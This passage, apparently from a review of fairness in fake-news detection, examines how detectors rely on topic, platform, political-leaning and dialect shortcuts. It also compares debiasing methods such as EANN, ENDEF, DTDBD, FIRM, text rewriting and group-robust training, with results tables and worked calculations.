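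The military and science figures are imprecise because they appear to come from small test groups. They are consistent with 37 of 38 military posts and 21 of 28 science posts being classified correctly. With only 28 posts, a score of 75% could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 90%. Lack of data doesn't by itself explain MMDFND's weakness on science, because the model does well on military posts, which are also rare in the training data (339 in total).

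To test the effect of topic size, Feng and colleagues built a version of the data with 1,282 to 1,627 posts per topic. The sum of FPED and FNED fell from 1.59 to 1.15 for MMDFND and by 38% for their own detector, but barely changed for DAMMFND, from 0.930 to 0.929. They conclude that imbalance between topics is a major but not sufficient cause of the disparity.

However, the new version doesn't isolate the effect of size because it also changed the fake rates. The share of fakes fell from 65% to 24% for military posts and from 76% to 55% for disasters. The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 49 points to 36. A detector that relied on each topic's usual label would have become more even across topics for that reason alone. Repeating the test with equal sizes but the original fake rates would separate the two explanations.

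### Left-leaning and right-leaning news

Political leaning attracts more public complaint than any other group attribute. *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2022), a Rutgers University study, tested five detectors on more than 100,000 articles from 24 American news sites. The study labelled each article according to its site's rating from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. The detectors used measurable properties of the text, such as length, emotional words and pronouns.

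Accuracy differed by less than 4 points between left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and neither side had a consistent advantage. But all five detectors labelled right-leaning articles as real less often than left-leaning ones, by 16 to 25 points. Park and colleagues treat this as bias, comparing it with a US legal standard under which a process counts as biased if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of the other's. For their most accurate detector, the rate for right-leaning articles was 60% of the rate for left-leaning ones.

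A perfect detector would have done worse by this standard. In the study's list of sites, 71.4% of left-leaning articles and 39.1% of right-leaning ones are labeled "real", so a detector that matched every label would have a ratio of 55% and a gap of 32 points, which is larger than that of any detector in the study.

Error rates tell a different story. Park and colleagues don't publish them, but they follow approximately from the accuracies, the gaps and the labels.

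| Detector | Accuracy | Parity gap | False positives, left | False positives, right | False negatives, left | False negatives, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87.9% | 25.3 points | 14% | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| Decision tree | 81.1% | 22.9 points | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Neural network | 78.3% | 20.9 points | 20% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Support vector machine | 64.0% | 15.6 points | 34% | 37% | 48% | 34% |
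| Logistic regression | 63.9% | 16.1 points | 35% | 38% | 47% | 32% |

The random forest has the largest parity gap, but its error rates are almost equal for the two groups. All five detectors wrongly flag articles from reliable right-leaning sites slightly more often than those from reliable left-leaning sites, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The two weakest detectors also miss far more of the articles from unreliable left-leaning sites, which helps those sites and leaves their readers less protected.

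The parity gap in this study also depends heavily on two sites. Drudge Report and Instapundit, both labeled "fake", supply 53% of the right-leaning articles. Without them, 83% of right-leaning articles would be labeled "real", a higher share than among left-leaning articles. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how many articles the data set's makers took from each site.

Park and colleagues have a serious argument for measuring parity, which is that the labels themselves may be unjust. Comparing error rates can't reveal this because errors are counted on the assumption that the labels are correct. Suppose fact-checkers wrongly mark 10% of one party's true posts as fake and none of the other's. A detector that copies the labels exactly would have no measured error-rate gap, yet it would flag true posts from only one party.

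Some evidence supports such doubts. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) finds such a departure in all six organisations it studied, including PolitiFact and Snopes. It also cites earlier work in which those two disagreed on 30.4% of final verdicts. *FACTors* (2025) used a program to score fact-checkers' reports for political bias and found that more organisations leaned left than right. However, a report's political tone is not evidence that its verdict is wrong, and the paper itself cautions that the scores are "not decisive".

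Using parity doesn't require disputed labels, but it does require assuming that both groups post the same share of fakes. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* that political groups share misinformation at different rates, so even unbiased policies could lead to more sanctions for one side. Their analysis included 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election.

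*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) reaches a similar result using Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. In this system on X, a note counts only if users with diverse views agree on it. Of the posts that users flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats. This makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to fact-checkers' politics, although Community Notes users also choose which posts to examine.

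A detector's errors can still be unfair when sharing rates differ between groups. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their baseline detector treated publishers differently depending on their political bias, which they consider undesirable. A shortcut could cause this. If most of the unreliable publishers in the training data lean right, for example, a detector could learn to treat right-leaning language as a sign of unreliability and wrongly flag reliable publishers that use it.

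### Dialect

A detector that treats casual spelling or unfamiliar grammar as a sign of fake news might also wrongly flag people who write in a regional or minority variety of English. The closest evidence comes from hate-speech detection. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which detectors disproportionately mislabelled tweets in African American English as toxic.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar problem in programs that identify emotions. In one comparison, the SpanEmo model's false positive rate was 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. Because these are error rates, a difference in how often the emotion occurs would not by itself explain the gap.

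Language models can also lose accuracy when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in Standard American English and asked them again in other varieties of English. In Indian English, the models correctly answered 81% to 91% of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Some of this loss may be random, because the models had already answered every question correctly and their scores could not rise. Repeating the questions in Standard American English would show how much.

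These results make dialect a plausible source of unfairness in fake-news detection, but they don't measure it. A fake-news detector could be tested with true posts that make the same claim in different varieties of English, so that if it flagged one variety more often, the claim could not be the reason.

### Tracing unequal errors to a shortcut

Unequal error rates can have causes other than a shortcut. One group's posts may be shorter, harder to verify or more often mislabelled. FineFake's social media posts, for instance, are far shorter than its news articles.

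Comparing false positives with false negatives helps narrow down the cause. If a group is harder to judge, both error rates should rise. If the detector relies on the group's usual label, false positives should rise and false negatives should fall where most items are fake, and the opposite should happen where most are real. The four Weibo-21 topics fit the second pattern. The platform that MDFEND flagged most in English also fits it if that platform was Reddit, because MDFEND would then have flagged at least two-thirds of the real items there and missed at most 10% of the fakes.

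This pattern is good evidence that a post's group is connected to the detector's verdict, but it does not identify the cue the detector uses. For example, disaster posts might contain more alarming language than finance posts. A detector that treated such language as a sign of falsehood would produce the same errors even if it did not detect the topic itself.

Changing the cue while keeping the claim fixed gives stronger evidence. Chalehchaleh and colleagues changed only the gender implied by a speaker's job title, so the small imbalance in Gemma-3 12B's verdicts can be attributed to that cue. Lai rewrote entertainment stories in the style of hard news, but DeepSeek made the same number of errors, so the test did not link those errors to style.

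To compare platforms, researchers could rewrite true Reddit posts in the style of a news agency, check that the claims had not changed, and compare the false positive rates. Suppose a detector wrongly flagged 60% of the original posts, 25% of the rewritten ones and 10% of true agency reports. The gap between the original posts and the agency reports would be 50 points, of which 35 would come from style. The remaining 15 could reflect harder claims, mislabelled posts or traces of the platform that the rewriting missed.

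## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

Training a detector to rely less on platform can test whether that reliance lowers accuracy and makes error rates uneven across platforms. If both problems shrink, that is good evidence that the reliance caused them, provided the change in training did nothing else that could help. Several research groups have run such experiments. Most of their methods improve accuracy or fairness but not clearly both. The main exception is FIRM, a method by Chen and colleagues.

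### Hiding the event from the detector

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) built EANN, a detector that learns to ignore which event a post is about. A feature extractor turns the post's text and image into a list of numbers. A classifier uses this list to predict whether the post is fake, and a discriminator uses the same list to predict the event.

Training compares each prediction with the right answer and calculates a loss, a number that is larger when the predictions are worse. If $L_d$ is the loss on fake news and $L_e$ is the loss on events, training adjusts the extractor and the classifier to minimise

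$$L_d-\lambda L_e,$$

while it adjusts the discriminator to minimise $L_e$. The minus sign favours features from which the discriminator can't tell the event, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. When the training and test data shared no events, adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.5% on Twitter posts and from 79.5% to 82.7% on Weibo posts.

Li, Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison, but hid the topic instead of the event and used training and test sets that covered the same topics. The table gives F1 and the sum of FPED and FNED, which measures how much error rates vary between topics. EDDFN is a detector that separates topic-specific features from shared ones, and the last two rows show results for simpler networks.

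| Detector and data | F1, topic not hidden | F1, topic hidden | Disparity, topic not hidden | Disparity, topic hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EANN, Chinese | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| EANN, English | 0.806 | 0.802 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| EDDFN, Chinese | 0.892 | 0.891 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| EDDFN, English | 0.834 | 0.822 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Convolutional network, Chinese | 0.914 | 0.886 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
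| Recurrent network, Chinese | 0.900 | 0.860 | 1.11 | 0.81 |

Hiding the topic lowered F1 every time and narrowed the disparity in five of the six comparisons. Together with the gains on new events, this is what we would expect if events and topics are shortcuts, because removing a shortcut lowers accuracy on test data that share it and raises accuracy on data that don't. Another explanation for the lower F1, from Li and colleagues, is that a post often belongs to several topics, so erasing topic also erases information about whether the post is true.

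### Giving the detector the topic

*MDFEND* takes the opposite approach and uses the topic openly. Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, pass each post through several small networks, called experts. Expert $i$ produces a list of numbers $r_i$. A gate receives a summary of the post and a list of numbers learned for its topic, and produces weights $a_i$ that add up to 1. The classifier then sees the weighted average

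$$v=\sum_i a_i r_i.$$

MDFEND had an F1 of 0.914 on Weibo-21, compared with 0.880 for a BERT model whose internal weights stayed fixed. Sharing data between topics also helped, as the same BERT model averaged 0.827 when Nan and colleagues trained a separate copy for each topic.

Nan and colleagues don't measure fairness, but Chen and colleagues (2024) did on FineFake. MDFEND was more accurate than BERT (76.2% vs. 72.6%) but had a larger platform gap (98.4 vs. 86.9 points), so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee smaller gaps. Publisher Style Aggregation, which uses an author's other posts, likewise raised accuracy by adding information about a group.

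### Learning the names separately

The names of people, companies and places can be shortcuts too. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) found that 3% of the Weibo posts naming Donald Trump in 2010–2017 were fake, compared with 67% in 2018. For Lionel Messi, the share rose from zero to 89%, although the earlier period had only eight posts about him.

Their method, ENDEF, trains two models side by side. One sees only the names in a post and gives a score $r_E$, and the other sees the full text and gives a score $r_P$. During training, the program combines the scores into a probability that the post is fake:

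$$\hat y=\sigma\left(\alpha r_P+(1-\alpha)r_E\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The total loss is the loss of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the loss of the names-only model. Once the names-only model accounts for the link between Trump and real news, the full-text model gains little by learning it as well. For new posts, the program drops the names-only model and uses $\sigma(r_P)$. The full-text model still sees the names, however, so it may learn some of the same links.

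Zhu and colleagues trained five detectors, with and without ENDEF, on items from 2017 or earlier and tested them on items from 2018, in Chinese and in English. ENDEF raised accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points, and made no difference in the tenth. BERT's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.5% in Chinese and from 84.4% to 85.0% in English. On data from a live system, the relative change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 0.8% to a rise of 2.0%. ENDEF also deletes or masks random words and names during training, which may account for some of the improvement.

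On the random split that Chen and colleagues used in 2025, ENDEF was no more accurate than BERT in English and 1.1 points more accurate in Chinese. The English result fits the idea that removing a shortcut helps mainly when the test data differ from the training data.

A related method, known as post-processing, corrects for bias after training. *Bias Mitigation for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection by Causal Intervention* (2022) applies it to detectors that compare an article with evidence. The method runs the detector once with the real evidence and once with altered evidence, then subtracts the second output from the first. The result should depend more on the evidence and less on the article's wording. The paper reports improvements on data sets from which the original bias had been removed, where such a correction should help most.

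### Learning from two teachers

Li and colleagues designed DTDBD to narrow the differences between topics without the loss of F1 that comes from hiding the topic. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a trained teacher model.

DTDBD trains a student model with two teachers. The "unbiased" teacher is trained, much like EANN, to produce features that don't reveal the topic. The student learns to reproduce this teacher's pattern of distances between the features of each pair of posts. The "clean" teacher is an accurate detector that uses topics, either MDFEND or M3FEND, and the student learns to match its predictions. After each pass through the data, DTDBD adjusts the weight of each teacher according to changes in the student's F1 and disparity.

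The table shows the results on Weibo-21, with M3FEND as the clean teacher.

| Training | F1 | Disparity between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 0.914 | 1.12 |
| Student trained to hide the topic | 0.897 | 0.68 |
| Unbiased teacher only | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| Clean teacher only | 0.919 | 1.10 |
| Both teachers | 0.929 | 0.75 |

With both teachers, the student's F1 rose and its disparity fell. This is useful evidence because the disparity is based on error rates, not on parity. But some of the rise in F1 came from imitating a stronger detector, since the clean teacher alone raised F1 with little effect on the disparity. The rise of 1.5 points is also small, roughly 28 posts if the test set was a fifth of the data, and the published scores include no range over repeated runs.

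In the English results, DTDBD's disparity was 0.27, less than half of M3FEND's 0.59, but its F1 was slightly lower, at 0.836 compared with 0.845. Li and colleagues suggest that the three English topics had too little in common for the student model to learn much that applied to all of them.

### When narrowing one gap widens another

A detector that can't use topic may rely more on platform. In Chen and colleagues' English data, EANN had a smaller topic gap than BERT (34.2 points compared with 42.3), but larger gaps for platform (88.6 compared with 86.7) and author (41.4 compared with 37.2).

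The next table shows how four debiasing methods differed from BERT, in percentage points. CDD is designed to remove bias from emotional wording.

| Method | Data | Accuracy | Topic gap | Platform gap | Author gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EANN | English | +0.1 | −8.1 | +1.9 | +4.2 |
| ENDEF | English | 0.0 | −7.4 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| CDD | English | +1.4 | −7.0 | +4.9 | −1.7 |
| DTDBD | English | +2.5 | −9.2 | +2.5 | −0.9 |
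| EANN | Chinese | +0.9 | −15.3 | +4.2 | −2.9 |
| ENDEF | Chinese | +1.1 | −7.0 | +5.9 | −4.4 |
| CDD | Chinese | +1.5 | −4.5 | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| DTDBD | Chinese | +0.3 | −5.8 | +6.3 | −2.0 |

In both languages, all four methods had a smaller topic gap than BERT but a larger platform gap. The eight comparisons are not independent, because the four in each language use the same BERT results. If BERT's platform gap happened to be unusually small, every method's gap would look large by comparison. The detectors also differ from BERT in ways other than debiasing, which could also affect the gaps. Still, the pattern is a good reason to measure every attribute that might matter, not only the one a method targets.

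### How FIRM works

FIRM is designed to avoid this problem by finding the troublesome groups itself, so it trains without topic, platform or author labels. It starts with BERT and a classifier trained in the ordinary way, then repeats the following steps.

1. **Split the data.** The program freezes BERT's weights and uses a small extra layer to assign each training item to one of $k$ subsets, based on BERT's features for the item, $\Phi(x)$. Chen and colleagues used two subsets for English and three for Chinese.

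2. **Find a bad split.** The program adjusts the extra layer to find the split, $A$, on which the frozen model does worst:

$$\max_A\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{\text{con}}^{(j)}+\lambda\,\text{Var}\left(L_{\text{con}}^{(1)},\dots,L_{\text{con}}^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{con}}^{(j)}$ is the contrastive loss in subset $j$, which adds up the following quantity over pairs of items $x$ and $x^+$ with the same label:

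$$-\log\frac{e^{\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x^+)}}{\sum_{x^*}e^{\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x^*)}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over items $x^*$ in the same subset. The loss is high when BERT's features don't separate fake items from real ones within the subset. The variance term favours splits in which the model does much worse on some subsets than on others.

3. **Keep the worst splits.** The program saves one split per pass and sorts them all from the highest loss to the lowest. It divides each loss by the highest one to get $\tilde L_1,\tilde L_2,\dots$, then finds the "elbow", the point where a steep fall gives way to a gentle one:

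$$\Delta_i=\tilde L_i-\tilde L_{i+1},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\,(\Delta_i-\Delta_{i+1}).$$

The program keeps the first $i^*+1$ splits. For example, if the losses are 1.00, 0.96, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.63, they fall by 0.04, 0.26, 0.04 and 0.03. The size of the fall changes most sharply after the second one, so $i^*=2$ and the program keeps three splits.

4. **Retrain the detector.** The program unfreezes BERT and trains it and the classifier, $f$, to do well and evenly on every split it kept. For split $i$, the loss to minimise is

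$$L_{\text{inv}}^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{\text{cls}}^{(j)}+\lambda\,\text{Var}\left(L_{\text{cls}}^{(1)},\dots,L_{\text{cls}}^{(k)}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}^{(j)}$ is the ordinary classification loss in subset $j$. Splits with higher losses count for more:

$$\min_{\Phi,f}\;\sum_i\alpha_iL_{\text{inv}}^{i},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{L_{\text{inv}}^{i}}}{\sum_l e^{L_{\text{inv}}^{l}}}.$$

The value of $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the detector may give up to make its losses more even across subsets. Suppose one version of a detector has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on two subsets, and another has 0.55 on both. The first has the lower total, 1.00 compared with 1.10, but its losses have a variance of 0.09, while the second's have none. The overall loss is the total plus $\lambda$ times the variance. With $\lambda=0.6$, which Chen and colleagues used for English, the first version's overall loss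 is about 1.05, so training still favors it. With $\lambda=5$, the value for Chinese, its overall loss is 1.45, so training favors the second version.

A detector can have equal losses across groups and still use a shortcut. In the earlier two-platform example, the platform rule is wrong 10% of the time on each platform and the content rule 20%. If FIRM split the posts by platform, neither rule's loss would vary between groups, so FIRM would still favour the platform rule for its lower total loss. Grouping the 200 posts that go against their platform's pattern would reveal the shortcut, but the extra layer splits posts by features alone, so it can't reliably pick them out. FIRM might therefore leave a shortcut in place if it is the best available predictor of the label.

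Earlier work on invariant risk minimisation, the method that inspired FIRM, also gives reason for caution. The method looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every group. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in simple linear models, it fails to find the best invariant predictor more often than it succeeds. With non-linear models, it can fail badly unless the test data are similar to the training data. These proofs may not apply to FIRM, which uses a different penalty, but the case for FIRM also has to rest on experiments.

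### FIRM's results

Chen and colleagues' results on a random split are averages over ten runs. The last row is the earlier calculation for a detector that makes no errors.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy | Topic gap | Platform gap | Author gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 77.1% | 42.3 | 86.7 | 37.2 |
| FIRM | English | 81.1% | 27.3 | 77.3 | 27.2 |
| FIRM with true group labels | English | 78.8% | 25.8 | 78.6 | 25.2 |
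| Perfect detector | English | 100% | 20.9 | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| BERT | Chinese | 82.3% | 55.6 | 49.9 | 18.3 |
| FIRM | Chinese | 88.2% | 45.5 | 46.6 | 11.3 |
| FIRM with true group labels | Chinese | 84.9% | 44.2 | 48.8 | 13.3 |
| Perfect detector | Chinese | 100% | 52.5 | 50.8 | 14.2 |

FIRM was more accurate than BERT and had smaller gaps on all three attributes in both languages. The 4.0-point gain in English amounts to about 135 of roughly 3,400 test items, too many to be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues also added FIRM to EANN, MDFEND and M3FEND, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 4.9 points and 17 of the 18 gaps narrowed.

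Their 2024 version gave similar results with four detectors on FineFake and PHEME. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, and 19 of the 20 gaps narrowed. But the two papers, which share most of their researchers, give conflicting counts of real and fake items in FineFake. No independent group appears to have published a replication of FIRM. DTDBD's Chinese result, from a separate group, gives some support to the idea that accuracy and fairness can improve together, but only for topic and with a different method.

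### Why accuracy rose on a random split

If a shortcut is useful in the test data, removing it should lower accuracy. But accuracy on a random split can still rise if the detector had relied on an easy cue instead of a better one, or had learned chance patterns in small groups. FIRM's gain could have come from correcting such mistakes.

The version with true group labels split the training data by the recorded topic, platform and author groups instead of searching for bad splits. If BERT's errors came mainly from relying on these three attributes, correcting that reliance directly should recover most of the lost accuracy. Its gaps were about as small as FIRM's, but it gained only 1.7 points of accuracy over BERT in English and 2.6 in Chinese, compared with FIRM's 4.0 and 5.9. More than half of FIRM's accuracy gain therefore came without a matching reduction in the gaps.

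Chen and colleagues attribute this result to FIRM also finding harmful groupings that nobody has recorded. FIRM might instead help because searching for splits with high losses makes the detector train on hard items, whether or not a shortcut made them hard.

Removing parts of the method gives some support to this second explanation. Without the variance penalty, the 2025 version was still right 78.7% of the time in English, 1.6 points better than BERT, but its author gap was wider than BERT's, at 39.5 points. In the 2024 paper, removing the penalty from the BERT version left its accuracy on FineFake unchanged at 75.7%. Some of the gain evidently doesn't depend on balancing the subsets.

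Chen and colleagues report that accuracy and fairness both improve as $\lambda$ and $k$ increase, up to a point. Beyond that point, results become more even but accuracy falls. FIRM therefore improves both only within a range of settings, which does not support a general rule that fairer detectors are more accurate.

Splitting the training data at random, with the rest of FIRM unchanged, would show how much the extra training helps on its own. Chen and colleagues could also report accuracy separately for items whose label differs from the usual one in their group, such as real Reddit posts and fake CNN articles. If FIRM works by weakening the platform shortcut, most of its gain should come from these items.

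### Whether the gaps narrowed only because of the measure

In Chinese, all three of FIRM's parity gaps are smaller than those of a perfect detector. A detector can only have gaps that small by making errors, so smaller parity gaps alone don't show that FIRM is fairer.

A rough calculation can separate out part of the effect. As shown earlier, if a detector has equal error rates in every group, its accuracy limits how large its parity gap can be, so any gap above that limit must come from unequal error rates.

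| Data and attribute | BERT's gap | BERT's limit | FIRM's gap | FIRM's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, topic | 42.3 | 12 | 27.3 | 14 |
| English, platform | 86.7 | 44 | 77.3 | 50 |
| English, author | 37.2 | 9 | 27.2 | 10 |
| Chinese, topic | 55.6 | 40 | 45.5 | 44 |
| Chinese, platform | 49.9 | 39 | 46.6 | 43 |
| Chinese, author | 18.3 | 11 | 11.3 | 12 |

FIRM is closer to the limit than BERT in every row, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from the way parity is measured. On the Chinese data, its gaps are close to what equal error rates would allow, although a detector with unequal error rates could also have gaps this size. On the English data, its error rates must still differ a good deal between groups. The limits are calculated from fake rates for the whole collection, so they are approximate for the test set.

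Chen and colleagues don't publish error rates by group, which would show whether their method helped the groups that had the most false positives. They do chart which of MDFEND's mistakes the method corrected. On the Chinese data, 92.1% of the corrections went in one direction, and they describe these as mostly true items that MDFEND had wrongly called fake. But they also say the pattern matches the mix of labels in the data, where most items are fake. That would fit better if the corrections were mostly fake items that MDFEND had called true. In either case, the chart can't show which groups benefited, because it combines them all.

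### Results on unseen topics and platforms

Testing on topics or platforms left out of training evaluates a debiasing method more directly, because the shortcut may no longer work there. Chen and colleagues held out a quarter or half of the topics or platforms for testing, and repeated this with different choices of what to hold out. The table gives average accuracy on the English data, with standard deviations for the held-out tests. DualEmo is a detector that compares the emotions in a post with those in its comments.

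| Detector | Random split | Half of topics unseen | A quarter of platforms unseen | Half of platforms unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 77.9% | 65.6 ± 1.3% | 68.7 ± 20.7% | 67.7 ± 18.5% |
| DualEmo | 78.5% | 69.1 ± 2.3% | 69.5 ± 15.4% | 64.3 ± 19.5% |
| CDD | 78.5% | 66.1 ± 2.1% | 65.3 ± 16.8% | 65.5 ± 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.7 ± 1.3% | 71.3 ± 14.5% | 65.6 ± 16.4% |
| FIRM | 81.1% | 72.8 ± 0.7% | 75.4 ± 10.2% | 71.2 ± 12.3% |

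FIRM had the highest average in every test. Its lead is clearest in the topic results, where it is large compared with the standard deviations. When half of the topics were missing, FIRM lost 8.3 points of accuracy, while the others lost 9.1 to 12.4.

The platform results are much less certain. FIRM's lead over the next-best detector is about 4 points, while the standard deviations run from 10 to 21 points. Much of this spread probably comes from which platforms were missing, since the share of fake news differs widely between platforms. FIRM may still have beaten the other detectors on nearly every choice of platforms, but the published averages don't show whether it did. The Chinese results with half of the platforms unseen are more precise. FIRM's accuracy was 77.6 ± 0.9%, and the next-best detector, CDD, reached 73.1 ± 2.6%.

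These tests don't include BERT, so they don't show how much FIRM's training adds to the model it builds on. They also don't report the gaps, so they don't show whether FIRM stays fairer on new platforms. CDD shows that debiasing doesn't guarantee robustness. It did no better than DualEmo on the random split and 3 points worse when half of the topics were unseen.

### Rewriting the text

Wan and colleagues change the text rather than the training procedure. Their method, SMF, uses a language model to rewrite every item before both training and testing. One version paraphrases the item, another summarises it and leaves out irrelevant details, and the third neutralises a chosen cue, such as sentiment.

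The table shows BERT's average accuracy on 16 data sets in which an inserted cue matched the label in training, but the relationship was reversed in the test.

| Inserted cue | No SMF | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
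| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

SMF weakened the four strong cues but did not remove them. When the cue was general rewriting, summaries raised BERT's accuracy from 17.3% to 44.1%, still far below its 78.1% on the original texts. Under the simple model used earlier, the share of verdicts that follow the cue fell from about 78% to 44%. Combining versions can help. On one set of vaccine posts with inserted sentiment, DeBERTa's accuracy was 44.8% with neutral rewriting alone and 69.2% when a summary was added.

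For age and gender, where the inserted cues were barely detectable, SMF lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that rewriting may slightly change whether an item is true. A similar drop is likely when SMF is used on other data without a strong shortcut. The method also works better against style shortcuts than topic shortcuts, because a good summary of a health story is still about health. Wan and colleagues don't compare error rates between groups, so SMF's effect on fairness is unknown.

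### Giving more weight to the exceptions

When the groups are known, training can give more weight to items whose label is uncommon in their group. In the two-platform example, these are the 100 true forum posts and the 100 fake posts from the news site. If each counts nine times, both platforms have a weighted fake rate of 50%, so the platform no longer predicts the label and the best rule relies on the content. As before, this rule is less accurate on the original data but keeps its accuracy if the platforms' fake rates change.

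Group-robust training, or group DRO, does something similar by minimising the loss of whichever group is worst off at the time:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta(x,y)\mid g\right],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$. The groups have to combine the attribute with the label, such as "true posts on the forum". In the two-platform example, the platform rule gets every post in that group wrong. The content rule is right 80% of the time in all four groups, so group-robust training would favour it.

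*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that this doesn't work if a network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group then has a training loss near zero, so there is nothing left to balance, even though the network still does badly on new items from the smaller groups. With stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit the training data, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points, while average accuracy stayed high. None of these experiments used fake news. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the method needs group labels for every training and validation item and can still produce a biased classifier. Platform labels are easier to get than topic labels, because the platform a post came from is usually known.

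Matching is another way to limit confounding. Medical researchers use propensity scores to compare treated patients with untreated ones who were about as likely to be treated. *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* adapts this idea to detectors. Its stated aim is better performance on other data, not higher absolute scores.

### Collecting more varied data

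Verhoeven and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcuts in the data, whereas the methods above try to stop a detector from learning them. They removed about 1.5 million duplicates and many damaged texts from a collection of news articles from 2017 to 2022, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They also masked publishers' references to themselves.

They then trained a DeBERTa detector and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

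| What was missing from training | Familiar articles | Unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The detector's performance did not drop on a major new event, and it dropped moderately on new topics and publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues had expected a larger drop on new publishers and found some early evidence that the variety of the training data helped. But variety helped much less with a kind of publisher missing from that data. When trained without right-leaning publishers, the detector did only a little better than guessing on their articles.

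The detector also scored only around 0.5 on familiar articles, though the publisher-level labels may account for some of the apparent errors. Verhoeven and colleagues note that methods for improving generalisation need more testing on large, diverse collections like this one.
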